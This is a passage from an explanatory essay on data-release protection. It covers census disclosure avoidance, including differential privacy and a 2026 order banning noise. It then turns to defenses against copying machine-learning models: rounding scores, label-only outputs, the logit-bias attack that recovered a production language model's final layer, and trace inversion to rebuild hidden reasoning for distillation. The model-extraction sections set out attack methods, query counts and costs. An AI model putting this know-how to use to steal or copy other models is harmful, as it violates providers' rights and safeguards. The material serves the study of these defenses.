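Epsilon also drew criticism. Bach calls it a "turning knob" that comes with no guidance on how far to turn it. The Bureau's value of 17.14 gives an extremely weak formal guarantee, since it allows a result to be $e^{17.14}$, or about 28 million, times more likely with a person's record than without it. That is the worst case for all the redistricting data about people combined, and any single count used a small part of the privacy budget. Still, the evidence that the 2020 system protected people comes mostly from the simulated attack, and much less from the formal guarantee. Differential privacy did at least require the Bureau to choose a value for epsilon and publish it.

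In 2022 the economist V. Joseph Hotz and co-authors called for a moratorium on differential privacy in federal statistics. They argued that it didn't let agencies weigh the costs and benefits of releasing new data, and that it prevented researchers from calculating an essentially unlimited number of statistics. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, a reply by researchers at the Bureau and several universities, points out that the Bureau chose the 2020 settings by weighing costs and benefits, using measures of accuracy that data users had helped develop. It also argues that no method could allow unlimited statistics and keep the data confidential, because enough accurate answers would let someone rebuild the confidential file.

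That reply seems right about unlimited statistics, but it doesn't show that the 2020 balance was good. Its argument about the accuracy of earlier data is stronger. Swapping also introduced errors, and many users didn't know their data had been altered because the Bureau kept the details secret. In 2010 outside researchers found mistakes in an earlier protection system only because other sources disagreed with the published figures, whereas for 2020 the Bureau published its code.

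European agencies have taken a middle course. Bach, of the EU's statistical office, Eurostat, describes the cell key method, which adds random noise that can't exceed a fixed maximum. The Australian Bureau of Statistics first proposed the method, and European statisticians recommended it for the 2021 EU census. If the same group of people appears in two tables, its count gets the same noise both times, so an attacker can't remove the noise by averaging repeated answers.

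Strict differential privacy rules out a maximum on the noise, since a published figure outside the range possible for one of two neighbouring datasets would rule that dataset out. Bach thinks a maximum is worthwhile because unlimited noise occasionally produces very large errors, and a census is valuable for its detail. Bach also argues that agencies can control the added risk by fixing all the tables in advance. Other researchers have claimed that averaging attacks on the method pose a sizeable risk.

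### The 2026 order

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) took effect on June 4 and applies to the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It prohibits noise infusion in every statistical product and makes coarsening the preferred method. Agencies may suppress figures only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would largely defeat the product's accuracy or usefulness. The agencies must still meet their legal duties of confidentiality.

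The order makes accurate and objective information a primary goal, but doesn't explain why noise is incompatible with it. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) notes that Census officials have since said noise erodes trust because it is difficult to explain. A department spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in its statistics, but did not respond to a request for examples (Michigan Public, *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, 2026). The department issued the order without public comment. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families believes it is unprecedented for such an order to override the statistical agencies' technical expertise and limit the methods they can use.

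The ban also covers record swapping and synthetic data, which the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) counts as noise. The Bureau therefore can't simply go back to its 2010 methods, and it will have to protect the 2030 census without either of the techniques it has relied on since 1990. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that the Bureau may still use one kind of randomness, probabilistic rounding, in which chance decides whether a figure goes up or down. This is allowed only for products other than the 2030 census, and an internal committee must approve each one.

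Hart, who heads the Data Foundation, a policy group, attended a public session on August 2 at which Census leaders defended the order, partly by arguing that users can see coarsening. Readers can tell that "10 to 19" is imprecise, but they may not realize that a published "14" stands for a true figure of 11. This is a serious point, especially for planners and local officials without statistical training. Users can in principle allow for noise if they know how the agency generated it, but the 2020 system then adjusted the noisy figures, which left errors that are much harder to describe.

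The officials also argued that the trade-off between accuracy, detail and confidentiality is a policy choice. Hart agrees, and cites epsilon as a policy decision that Bureau staff had long presented as technical. On this view, accountable officials can reasonably put accuracy first. Supporters can add that the National Academies knew of no case in which anyone outside the Bureau had identified people from the older, swapped tables.

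Opponents reply that the order doesn't guarantee accuracy. The Association of Public Data Users, in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), argues that modern methods often produce more accurate figures than rounding. In the example of the three Hispanic residents, rounding to the nearest ten gives 0, an error of three people, while noise at an epsilon of 1 gives an average error of less than one. Noise loses this advantage when an agency has to split the same privacy budget across many tables.

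The association's other main worry is the loss of detail. In Kansas, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, and the Bureau may have to combine figures for such places with their neighbours' or withhold them. It may also have to report ages in groups of five or ten years instead of the single years that schools use for planning. John Abowd, who led the Bureau's adoption of differential privacy, told NPR that he expected most political mapmakers to find coarsened redistricting data unusable. The association says that even critics of the 2020 system are worried.

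Ted argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that without noise, an attacker can again be sure that every published figure is correct. Of the points about confidentiality, this one follows most directly from the 2010 attack. Ted expects future releases to be either much less useful or very unsafe.

People on both sides have suspected political motives, which officials deny. Conservative groups had campaigned against the 2020 method, and America First Legal, co-founded by a senior White House aide, sued to force new census results even though the method added no noise to the state populations. A court ruled that the suit came too late. But Alabama's state government had also opposed the method earlier, as had many demographers with no evident interest in the politics, and concern about accuracy is enough to explain the demographers' opposition.

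### What has happened since

On August 4 the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it had no release date for the 2025 one-year estimates from the American Community Survey, its large annual survey, because it was still looking for methods that complied with the order. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, asked the Commerce Secretary on September 4 to resolve the problem. Jarosz (2026) started an online discussion, *ACS Data Delay*, on August 4, and a user there was still asking on September 16 whether the delay was indefinite.

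Other products will change slowly or not at all. The Bureau plans to complete the transition for the American Community Survey by 2029 and to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027. Most of its economic indicators already use suppression and are unaffected. Data already published will not change.

Accounts of the August 2 session conflict on how much data will be lost. Hart reports that no products will be discontinued. According to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), which relied on attendees' notes, officials confirmed that the Bureau would stop publishing entire data sets. Perhaps each series will continue with some of its tables missing, but the Bureau has not published a full list. Hart also reports that the Bureau has not decided how to assess disclosure risk without differential privacy's method of adding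 up privacy losses. Until it does, nobody can say how much detail is safe to publish. A new administration could also revoke the order before 2030.

### When coarsening is enough

Ted accepts that coarsening can work when statistics are already coarse and an agency publishes few of them, such as a handful of state-level tables rounded to the nearest thousand. An attacker then has far fewer equations than unknowns, and a very large number of different databases will fit the published statistics.

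Large groups help because one person rarely changes a rounded total for a million people, and because a large group usually contains a mixture of answers. Size alone doesn't guarantee protection. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* gives the hypothetical example of a table showing that all ten 43-year-old men of one ethnicity in a postal area have cancer. The table reveals every man's diagnosis without any reconstruction, and rounding the count wouldn't help. Tables about large groups are also vulnerable to differencing.

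The decennial census deliberately breaks these conditions because its users want billions of figures about very small places. Model providers can't limit themselves to a few releases either, because their business is to answer queries.

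## Does rounding scores or returning only labels stop a model from being copied?

An attacker can use a model's exact scores to set up equations and solve for its parameters. Rounding the scores or returning only a label gives the attacker less information per query. How well this protects the model depends on how many queries the attacker can make and how exact a copy they need.

### From equations to inequalities

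Logistic regression is the simplest case. As described earlier, an attacker can undo the conversion from the total to the score $p$, which gives one linear equation in the $d$ weights $w$ and the constant $b$:

$$w\cdot x+b=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $x$ is the input, and $d+1$ queries give enough equations to find every unknown.

With a rounded score, the equation gives only a range for the total. If scores are rounded to two decimal places, a score of 0.97 means the total lies between 3.32 and 3.66, while a score of 0.50 means it lies between -0.02 and 0.02, a range about nine times narrower. Rounding therefore hides the least about inputs on which the model is undecided, and the attacker can search for those inputs.

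Several ranges together narrow the possibilities further. Suppose a model has one weight, which is 0.5, and the attacker knows that the constant is zero. The model returns scores to two decimal places:

| Input | Rounded score | The weight must lie between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.468 and 0.511 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.486 and 0.510 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.494 and 0.517 |

Together, the three answers narrow the weight to between 0.494 and 0.510. Rounded scores never determine the weight exactly, but after enough queries the copy gives the same answer as the original on almost every input.

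A label is the coarsest range, because it shows only whether the total is above or below zero, but an attacker who chooses inputs well can still learn from it. If the model has one input value, the label changes at a single threshold, which the attacker can find by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range. Twenty queries locate the threshold to within a millionth of the original range, whereas random inputs would take about a million. An attacker cannot learn the overall scale of the weights from labels, because doubling every weight and the constant leaves every label unchanged. A copy made from labels alone can therefore reproduce the model's decisions but not its confidence in them.

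### The attacks on Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of model extraction attacks on commercial services. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, then tried to copy those models through the ordinary interface. BigML let customers charge others for using their models. Copying logistic regressions on Amazon took 278 to 1,485 queries and cost 3 to 15 cents. The copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested.

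BigML's models were decision trees, which sort an input by applying a series of tests until they reach an endpoint. A tree has no equations for an attacker to solve, but each endpoint had its own confidence value, which identified the endpoint an input had reached. By changing one input value at a time and seeing when the confidence value changed, the team worked out the tests. They needed 1,150 queries for a tree that classified loan applicants and 4,013 for one built from a survey on how Americans like their steak. Copying either tree would have cost less than buying a larger number of predictions from it.

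BigML already rounded its confidence values to five decimal places, while Amazon gave 16 significant digits. In the team's tests on regressions with several classes, rounding to four or five places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but it still did far better than attacks that used only labels. Rounding to three or four places severely hampered the attack on most decision trees that predict a class, because more endpoints then shared the same value. It made no difference to trees that predict a number, since the prediction itself identifies the endpoint.

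Tramèr and colleagues also tested the obvious next step, which is to return no scores at all:

| Model copied | What the attacker saw | Average queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class regression | Exact scores | 41 | Agreed on every input tested |
| Two-class regression | Labels, searching for the boundary | About 2,050 | Recovered the boundary closely |
| Two-class regression | Labels, retraining a copy in rounds | 827 | Over 99% agreement |
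| Regression with several classes | Exact scores | 260 | Agreed on every input tested |
| Regression with several classes | Labels | 26,000 | Over 99.9% agreement |
| Small neural network | Exact scores | 5,410 | Over 99.9% agreement |
| Small neural network | Labels | 108,200 | About 99% agreement on test data |

Returning only labels made copying 20 to 100 times more expensive, but at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, even the most expensive attack in the table would have cost about $11. The paper calls it unclear whether larger attacks on neural networks would save money compared with paying for predictions. An attacker with another motive, such as getting past a fraud detector, would care less about the price.

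### What active learning says about labels and noise

Many extraction attacks need only labels because machine learning researchers had already studied how to learn from as few labels as possible. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) showed that any such algorithm that can make up its own examples is also an extraction attack, with the same number of queries and the same chance of success. The attacker runs the algorithm and sends its examples to the model's provider instead of a human labeller. Any advance that lets these algorithms learn from fewer labels therefore also lets attackers copy a model with fewer queries.

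A provider might respond by sometimes giving the wrong label on purpose, which is output perturbation. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that this fails if the errors are random and every label is more likely to be right than wrong. The attacker can ask the same question repeatedly and take the most common answer. If an attack needs $q$ queries without noise, and each label is wrong with a probability of at most $\rho$, this strategy needs

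$$\frac{8}{(1-2\rho)^2}\;q\,\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

queries, where $\delta$ sets the attacker's risk of failure. At $\rho=0.4$ the fraction equals 200, so the number of queries rises sharply but the attack still works. A better algorithm needs much less. In their experiment on a linear classifier with 64 inputs, extraction took 900 queries, or 9 cents, without noise. With 40% of labels wrong, it took 36,546 queries and $3.65. Honest customers would have been getting the wrong answer two times in five.

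The proof assumes that each answer is randomized independently. If a provider always gave the same wrong label for the same input, repeating a query would not help an attacker, but the attacker could presumably ask about slightly different inputs instead. The proof also does not rule out defenses whose noise depends on the input, such as noise concentrated near the boundary between two classes, where a wrong label does honest users the least harm. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested one such defense, which answers each query with a slightly different model. It defeated the most efficient active learning algorithms, but a simpler method that learned from randomly chosen inputs still worked. They concluded that a provider might have to sacrifice accuracy to prevent extraction.

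### Recovering neural networks exactly

Neural networks with several layers don't give the attacker linear equations directly, but in many of them the output consists of straight pieces. In a common design called ReLU, each neuron passes on its total if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. As the input moves along a line, the output changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off, which changes the slope. An attacker with exact scores can find these bends, each of which reveals something about one neuron's weights. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) traces this approach from networks with 620 parameters in 2020 to one with about 1.25 million in 2024. The approach relied on raw outputs at 64-bit precision.

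Rounding looks like a strong defense in at least one test. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a 2026 MIT course report, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested it on small networks. An existing attack succeeded in eight of nine runs at full precision, but failed in every run when they rounded the outputs to 32 bits, a change far too small for users to notice.

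The existing attack measures slopes by changing the input very slightly, and rounding erases the effect of such small changes. Noman and colleagues therefore designed an attack that compares inputs as far apart as possible without a bend in the output between them. The output then changes by many rounding steps, so an error of one step has little effect on the measured slope. This attack succeeded in five of six runs at 18 bits but only one of six at 16. Sending more queries didn't help, because at 16 bits the inputs have to be so far apart that a bend nearly always lies between them.

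So there is a level of rounding that stops this particular attack and affects users little. At 16 bits, the average change to an output was about five parts in a million. But there is little evidence for where that level lies. The networks had at most about 3,300 parameters and were trained on random data, and the attacker knew the size of the rounding step. In one test on a network with two hidden layers (layers between input and output), the attack still worked at 8 bits and failed only at 4. That result doesn't fit the researchers' conclusion that 8 bits is safe, and 8 bits is already about as coarse as rounding to two decimal places.

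An attacker who gets only labels can't see slopes, but the boundary between two classes also consists of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches. Carlini and colleagues showed that the shape of this boundary can be enough to work out the weights. They demonstrated the method on an image classifier with 935,370 parameters, which the best earlier label-only attack would have needed $2^{256}$ steps to copy. This was a proof of concept that partly relied on information a real attacker wouldn't have. The team computed some quantities from the network's internals, assumed they had already recovered the earlier layers perfectly, and didn't count the time needed to sort the bends by neuron, which would have taken weeks.

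Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) later pointed out in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that this attack struggles with neurons that are almost always switched on. The attack has to observe a neuron switching to recover it, which becomes exponentially harder for these neurons as the network gets deeper. The paper proposes getting the missing weights from the next layer instead.

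In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) carried out what they believe is the first attack on trained networks with many layers that used only labels from start to finish. They copied handwritten-digit and clothing classifiers with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) made the slow sorting step several orders of magnitude faster and extended the approach to LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network from the 1990s.

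These results show that withholding scores doesn't make exact recovery impossible in principle, but they are far from threatening a large commercial model. Ito and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's layout and can submit any numbers as input, and that the network uses high-precision arithmetic. A language model accepts only tokens, so an attacker can't change its input by a tiny amount. It is also vastly larger than the networks in these attacks and has components that the attacks can't handle.

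### Copies that only need to be good

Most attackers don't need the exact weights. In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) measured how coarser scores affect an attacker who wants a working classifier. The attacker sent 50,000 images from a public collection to the original model and trained a copy on the answers. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly by the original model and by the best copy from any attack the team tried.

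| Task | Original | Copy from full scores | Copy from scores to one decimal place | Copy from labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of object | 93.7 | 87.9 | 87.4 | 86.2 |
| 100 kinds of object | 75.1 | 66.0 | 64.8 | 61.2 |
| 256 kinds of object | 85.7 | 83.0 | 81.8 | 75.8 |
| 200 species of bird | 82.2 | 71.3 | 66.3 | 53.3 |

Rounding scores to one decimal place made little difference except in classifying birds. Returning only labels mattered much more when there were many similar classes. A student model can learn from scores which wrong answers are nearly right, and there is more of this to learn with 200 kinds of bird than with ten kinds of object.

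Returning only labels also hurts customers, who often use a low top score as a warning that an input is unlike the model's training data. Tang and colleagues found that with labels alone this warning was no better than chance. Their own defense groups similar lists of scores and returns one representative list for each group. It held the best copy on the 256-object task to 75.2%, about as low as labels did, and with moderate settings it preserved most of the warning's value.

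The groups had to stay consistent over time, because two coarse answers to the same query can together reveal more than either does alone. Overlapping census tables had the same problem. In a version where a new group could change the answer to an old query, an attacker who sent every query twice could recover the affected scores with roughly a third less error.

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that experiments like these exaggerate what an attacker takes from the model, because reported success comes mostly from the attacker's access to suitable data. It recommends testing attackers who have little or no such data. The paper is probably right that 83% accuracy on the 256-object task doesn't measure skill taken from the original. This doesn't help a provider much, though, because coarsening can't withhold data the attacker already has.

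### What log-probabilities gave away

Exact scores from language models reveal part of the model itself. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of $h$ internal numbers by a large matrix to get one logit for each token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while $h$, the model's width, is usually a few thousand. Every list of logits is therefore a combination of the same $h$ columns of that matrix, whatever the prompt.

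*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on models that companies were selling at the time. If an attacker collects complete lists of logits for more than $h$ prompts, where $h$ is the model's width, each list after the first $h$ is a linear combination of earlier ones. The attacker can find the width, which providers had kept secret, by counting the lists collected before this starts to happen. The lists also determine the model's final weight matrix, except for an unknown $h \times h$ transformation.

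No provider known to the team returned log-probabilities for every token. OpenAI's interface showed them for only the five most likely tokens, but it also offered a feature called logit bias, which let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely, for example to keep an answer to a fixed format. An attacker could use logit bias to bring hidden tokens into the top five and work out their log-probabilities. This resembles differencing in census tables, where subtracting one published total from another can reveal a withheld figure.

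*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* describes an attack that, with OpenAI's permission, recovered the last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. The models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. The researchers also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI asked them not to publish, and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000.

Hiding the log-probabilities would not have stopped the attack, because an attacker who could still use logit bias could infer the scores from which token ranked first. The best method of this kind took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available, and was somewhat less precise. Removing logit bias would have stopped the attack but also taken a useful feature from customers. A less disruptive remedy was to forbid using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request, which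 the researchers estimated would make the attack about ten times as expensive.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive, and many other providers have since restricted log-probabilities. Coarsening outputs and limiting what customers can adjust was a sensible response to a proven weakness, but it protected only a small part of the model. The researchers saw no obvious way to extract more than the last layer, and said that learning that layer had no immediate practical consequences.

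### Estimating a hidden probability from repeated answers

A provider that hides log-probabilities usually still gives out samples from them, because a language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Anyone can ask the same question $n$ times and count how often a particular token comes first. If its true probability is $p$, the standard error of this estimate is

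$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p=0.3$ and $n=10{,}000$, the standard error is about 0.005, so the estimate will usually fall between 0.29 and 0.31. That is about as precise as a score rounded to two decimal places.

Halving the error takes four times as many samples, so reducing the standard error to 0.00005 would take about 84 million. A token with a probability of one in 100,000 would probably not appear in 10,000 answers. The attack on the last layer needed precise values for thousands of tokens, including very unlikely ones, so sampling is a poor substitute for log-probabilities in that attack. If the provider always returns the most likely token, an attacker can't estimate probabilities by counting answers.

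Averaging also works against random noise that a provider adds to its scores, as Tang and colleagues and Noman and colleagues both note. It doesn't work against ordinary rounding, which gives the same answer every time, but an attacker can still change the question slightly and combine the ranges implied by the rounded scores.

For distillation, an attacker doesn't need to estimate the probabilities at all. A student that trains on full scores minimises the cross-entropy $-\sum_k p_k\log q_k$ between the teacher's probabilities and its own. A student that trains on the teacher's text sees only the token the teacher happened to pick, and minimises $-\log q_k$ for that token. Since the teacher picks token $k$ with probability $p_k$, the average over many samples is

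$$\mathbb{E}_{k\sim p}\left[-\log q_k\right]=-\sum_k p_k\log q_k$$

Training on text sampled from the teacher pushes the student towards the same probabilities as training on the scores, but with more noise, which an attacker can compensate for by collecting more text. By contrast, when a classifier always returns its most likely label, the other probabilities can affect the answer only if the attacker changes the input.

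Hiding log-probabilities can make it very expensive, or impossible in practice, to recover part of a language model exactly, but a student model can still learn from the text that customers pay for. However, the large providers no longer show the full reasoning behind an answer, so a student cannot train on it.

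## Does hiding or summarising a model's reasoning stop distillation?

How well hiding a model's reasoning prevents distillation depends on how much of that reasoning attackers can rebuild from the answers and summaries customers still get. In mathematics experiments with small models, attackers rebuilt most of the reasoning that was useful for training their student models. There is less evidence for programming and for the most capable models, and some of it suggests that hiding the reasoning helps providers.

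### What a student learns from a trace

In the earlier example, the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21. A student that trains on only the question and the answer can memorise them, but it learns almost nothing that would help with two other numbers. The trace shows that dividing 1071 by 462 leaves a remainder of 147, dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and dividing 147 by 21 leaves 0. A student that trains on the trace can repeat those steps on any two numbers.

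Suppose the teacher answers question $x$ with a trace of tokens $t_1,\dots,t_m$ followed by the answer $y$. A student that sees all of it minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log q(t_i\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\;-\;\log q(y\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_m)$$

Each term in the loss trains the student to predict one small step from the text before it. Without the trace, only $-\log q(y\mid x)$ is left, and the student has to learn to produce the answer directly from the question. This training can even make the student worse, because it learns to skip working that it used to write out.

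Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning trace, but the Claude 4 models return summaries, according to AWS's documentation page *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026).

The summaries that providers show can be quite detailed. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, found that the median summary from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had about 592 tokens, and that summarising typically cut the reasoning to about a quarter of its length. Anthropic writes that its summaries preserve the "key ideas" of Claude's reasoning while "preventing misuse". A summary seems unlikely to fully do both if the key ideas are what a student model needs. Competitors appear to want them. Anthropic accused Moonshot, one of the laboratories it named in February, of trying to "extract and reconstruct" Claude's traces.

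### DistillGuard

Jiang's DistillGuard compares nine defenses under identical conditions. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model that stood in for a commercial one. It answered 10,000 prompts: 3,000 maths problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 general requests. Jiang stored the answers, applied each defense to them separately, and trained a fresh copy of a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each version.

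Every student was then tested on the same three benchmarks. MATH-500 has 500 competition maths problems, HumanEval+ has 164 Python tasks, and MT-Bench has 80 short conversations that another model marks out of ten. The last column shows how the defense would affect honest customers. It gives the teacher's own MATH-500 score with the defense applied to its answers, calculated from the losses Jiang reports.

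| Defense | Student, MATH-500 (%) | Student, HumanEval+ (%) | Student, MT-Bench | Teacher, MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 78 |
| Light paraphrasing | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 78 |
| Medium paraphrasing | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 78 |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 72 |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 75 |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 68 |
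| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 60 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 13 |
| Cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 68 |
| Cut off at 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 75 |

Of the 27 student scores under a defense, 26 are within about 7% of the corresponding score without one. Heavy paraphrasing produced the best maths score in the table, probably by luck, since a score near 68% on 500 questions has a standard error of about two points. Jiang argues that students can learn just as much from a paraphrase that stays correct and keeps its meaning. Paraphrasing did hurt customers, because it sometimes broke working code, which cut the teacher's programming score by 9% to 12%.

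Giving wrong answers also hurt the teacher more than the student. With 30% of the answers wrong, the student's maths and programming performance hardly changed and its conversation score fell from 8.20 to 7.63, while the teacher's maths score fell by nearly a quarter.

Removing the reasoning was the only defense that seemed to work, and only in maths, where the student model's score fell from 67.8% to 31.4%. Its programming performance didn't fall at all. Jiang suggests that a program already contains the method, so a student can learn from the code without any commentary.

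The maths result is probably less impressive than it looks. Jiang ran the teacher with its separate reasoning mode off, so the defense deleted the working from the visible reply. The main providers hide only the trace and still let the model explain its answer. The teacher's own score also fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, which is odd because deleting the working afterwards shouldn't make a correct answer wrong. Jiang treats the fall as the harm to users from losing the reasoning, but it seems more likely that the deletion lost or garbled many of the final answers. In that case, the student's training data had damaged answers as well as no reasoning.

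The other eight defenses failed to lower the student's maths score, but there may have been no gain for them to prevent. Jiang doesn't give the student's score before training, but Zhang and colleagues measured the same model at 71.2% on MATH500, the same set of problems. The two teams may have run the test differently. If the figures are comparable, distillation without any defense left the student slightly worse at maths than it started. The defenses' failure to lower the score would then be little evidence of how well they would work against a student that was learning.

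Jiang tested a naive attacker that sent each prompt once and trained on whatever came back. Jiang argues that defenses that fail against this attacker should also fail against cleverer ones, but cleverer attackers might defeat defenses that worked in this test. Libon and colleagues found that whether a defense appears to work can depend on how fully attackers use their access, even when that access is the same. Jiang's teacher and student models also came from the same family, which Jiang thinks may have made copying easier.

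### Rebuilding the reasoning

Zhang and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker, one who changes the training data in response to the defense. Their method, trace inversion, uses a second reasoning model that anyone can run and that shows its full traces. The attacker collects that model's traces, summarises them in the provider's style, and trains an inversion model to generate a trace from a question, summary and answer. The inversion model then generates traces for the provider's answers, and the student model trains on those. These traces don't have to match the provider's original reasoning, as long as they lead sensibly to good answers.

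The researchers could check the rebuilt traces directly when the target was DeepSeek-R1, an open model that shows its reasoning. The traces rebuilt with help from a much weaker model averaged about 5,000 tokens, compared with 6,100 for the real ones, and the two overlapped by roughly half. A model asked to reconstruct the reasoning without being trained to do so produced traces of only about 1,000 tokens.

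Their main target was GPT-5.4 mini, which hides its reasoning traces. They collected its answers to 10,000 questions and trained two student models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of questions each student got right in maths (MATH500), in a mix of physics, chemistry and maths (JEEBench), and in programming (LiveCodeBench).

| What the student trained on | Qwen: maths | Qwen: science | Qwen: code | Llama: maths | Llama: science | Llama: code |
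|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 42.1 | 16.6 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 0.8 | 13.0 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 16.4 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| Traces rebuilt with R1's help | 76.0 | 43.7 | 28.9 | 52.4 | 19.9 | 10.0 |
| The same, without summaries | 71.8 | 41.6 | 27.7 | 47.2 | 16.6 | 9.7 |
| Traces rebuilt with a weak model's help | 73.2 | 31.6 | 25.6 | 48.3 | 16.8 | 10.2 |
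| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 | 59.6 | 23.8 | 9.8 |
| The weak model's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 22.9 | 48.8 | 11.3 | 9.1 |

Llama scored 42.1% in maths before any of this training, 52.4% after training on rebuilt traces, and 16.4% after training on answers and summaries. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the 36-point gap between the last two scores, but only about 10 points of it are a gain from the rebuilt traces. The other 26 are the drop caused by training on answers and summaries. With rebuilt traces, Qwen gained about 5 points in maths and 15 in science over its scores before this training. Neither model got better at programming.

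Training on R1's own traces improved Qwen about as much as training on the rebuilt traces did, and improved Llama more. R1 is roughly as capable as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests and shows its full reasoning, so an attacker who already had R1 would gain little by targeting GPT-5.4 mini. The researchers acknowledge this and expect trace inversion to matter most when the target is much stronger than any open model the attacker can use.

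The rows with the weak 1.5-billion-parameter model are closer to that situation. Training on that model's own traces made Qwen worse. Training on traces it helped rebuild from GPT-5.4 mini's output left Qwen 2 points above its untrained score in maths and 3 points above in science, while Llama gained 6 points in maths and almost nothing in science. These gains are modest, but the attack was small. In a separate run where R1 helped rebuild the traces, Qwen's maths score rose from 67.0% with 5,000 queries to 80.8% with 15,000, nearly 10 points above its untrained score. Collecting 10,000 answers cost $173.

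Withholding the summaries as well, as Anthropic's newer models do by default, lowered the attacker's scores with Qwen by only about 4 points in maths and 2 in science, probably because the visible answers already contain much of the working. One question asks for the number $k$ that makes $k\vec a+\vec b$ parallel to $\vec a-3\vec b$, where $\vec a=(1,2)$ and $\vec b=(-3,2)$. GPT-5.4 mini's answer writes out both vectors, $(k-3,\,2k+2)$ and $(10,-4)$, sets their components in proportion and solves for $k=-1/3$, which leaves little for an inversion model to reconstruct.

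In *RECAST*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) also rebuilt reasoning from Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers, but they didn't train a student model on it, so it isn't clear that a student would learn anything from it.

### Why reinforcement learning closes the gap

Jiang and Zhang and colleagues tested their student models straight after distillation, but a serious competitor would probably keep training. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that the next stage would be reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts and needs no teacher. The model writes many solutions to a problem with a known answer, and the training makes the correct ones more likely.

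The team first checked whether an attacker would have reason to use both distillation and reinforcement learning. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, averaged 2.2% on three maths tests before either stage. Distillation alone raised this to 19.8%, reinforcement learning alone to 24.3%, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning to 30.5%.

The combination works because the two stages do different things. Distillation heavily penalises a student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher writes, so the student spreads its probability over many approaches, including some it carries out badly. It still makes many mistakes, but it occasionally solves problems it never solved before. Reinforcement learning then makes the approaches that worked more likely. It can only reward successes that happen, so it depends on the student having some chance of success to begin with.

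If a student solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With 128 attempts, a student with a success rate of $p=0.001\%$ per attempt has about one chance in 800 of earning any reward. At $p=2\%$ the chance is 92%, and at $p=10\%$ a reward is practically certain. If good traces raised a student from almost nothing to 10% and rough ones raised it to only 2%, the first student would look five times better when tested straight after distillation. But both would succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to work, which may largely remove the difference.

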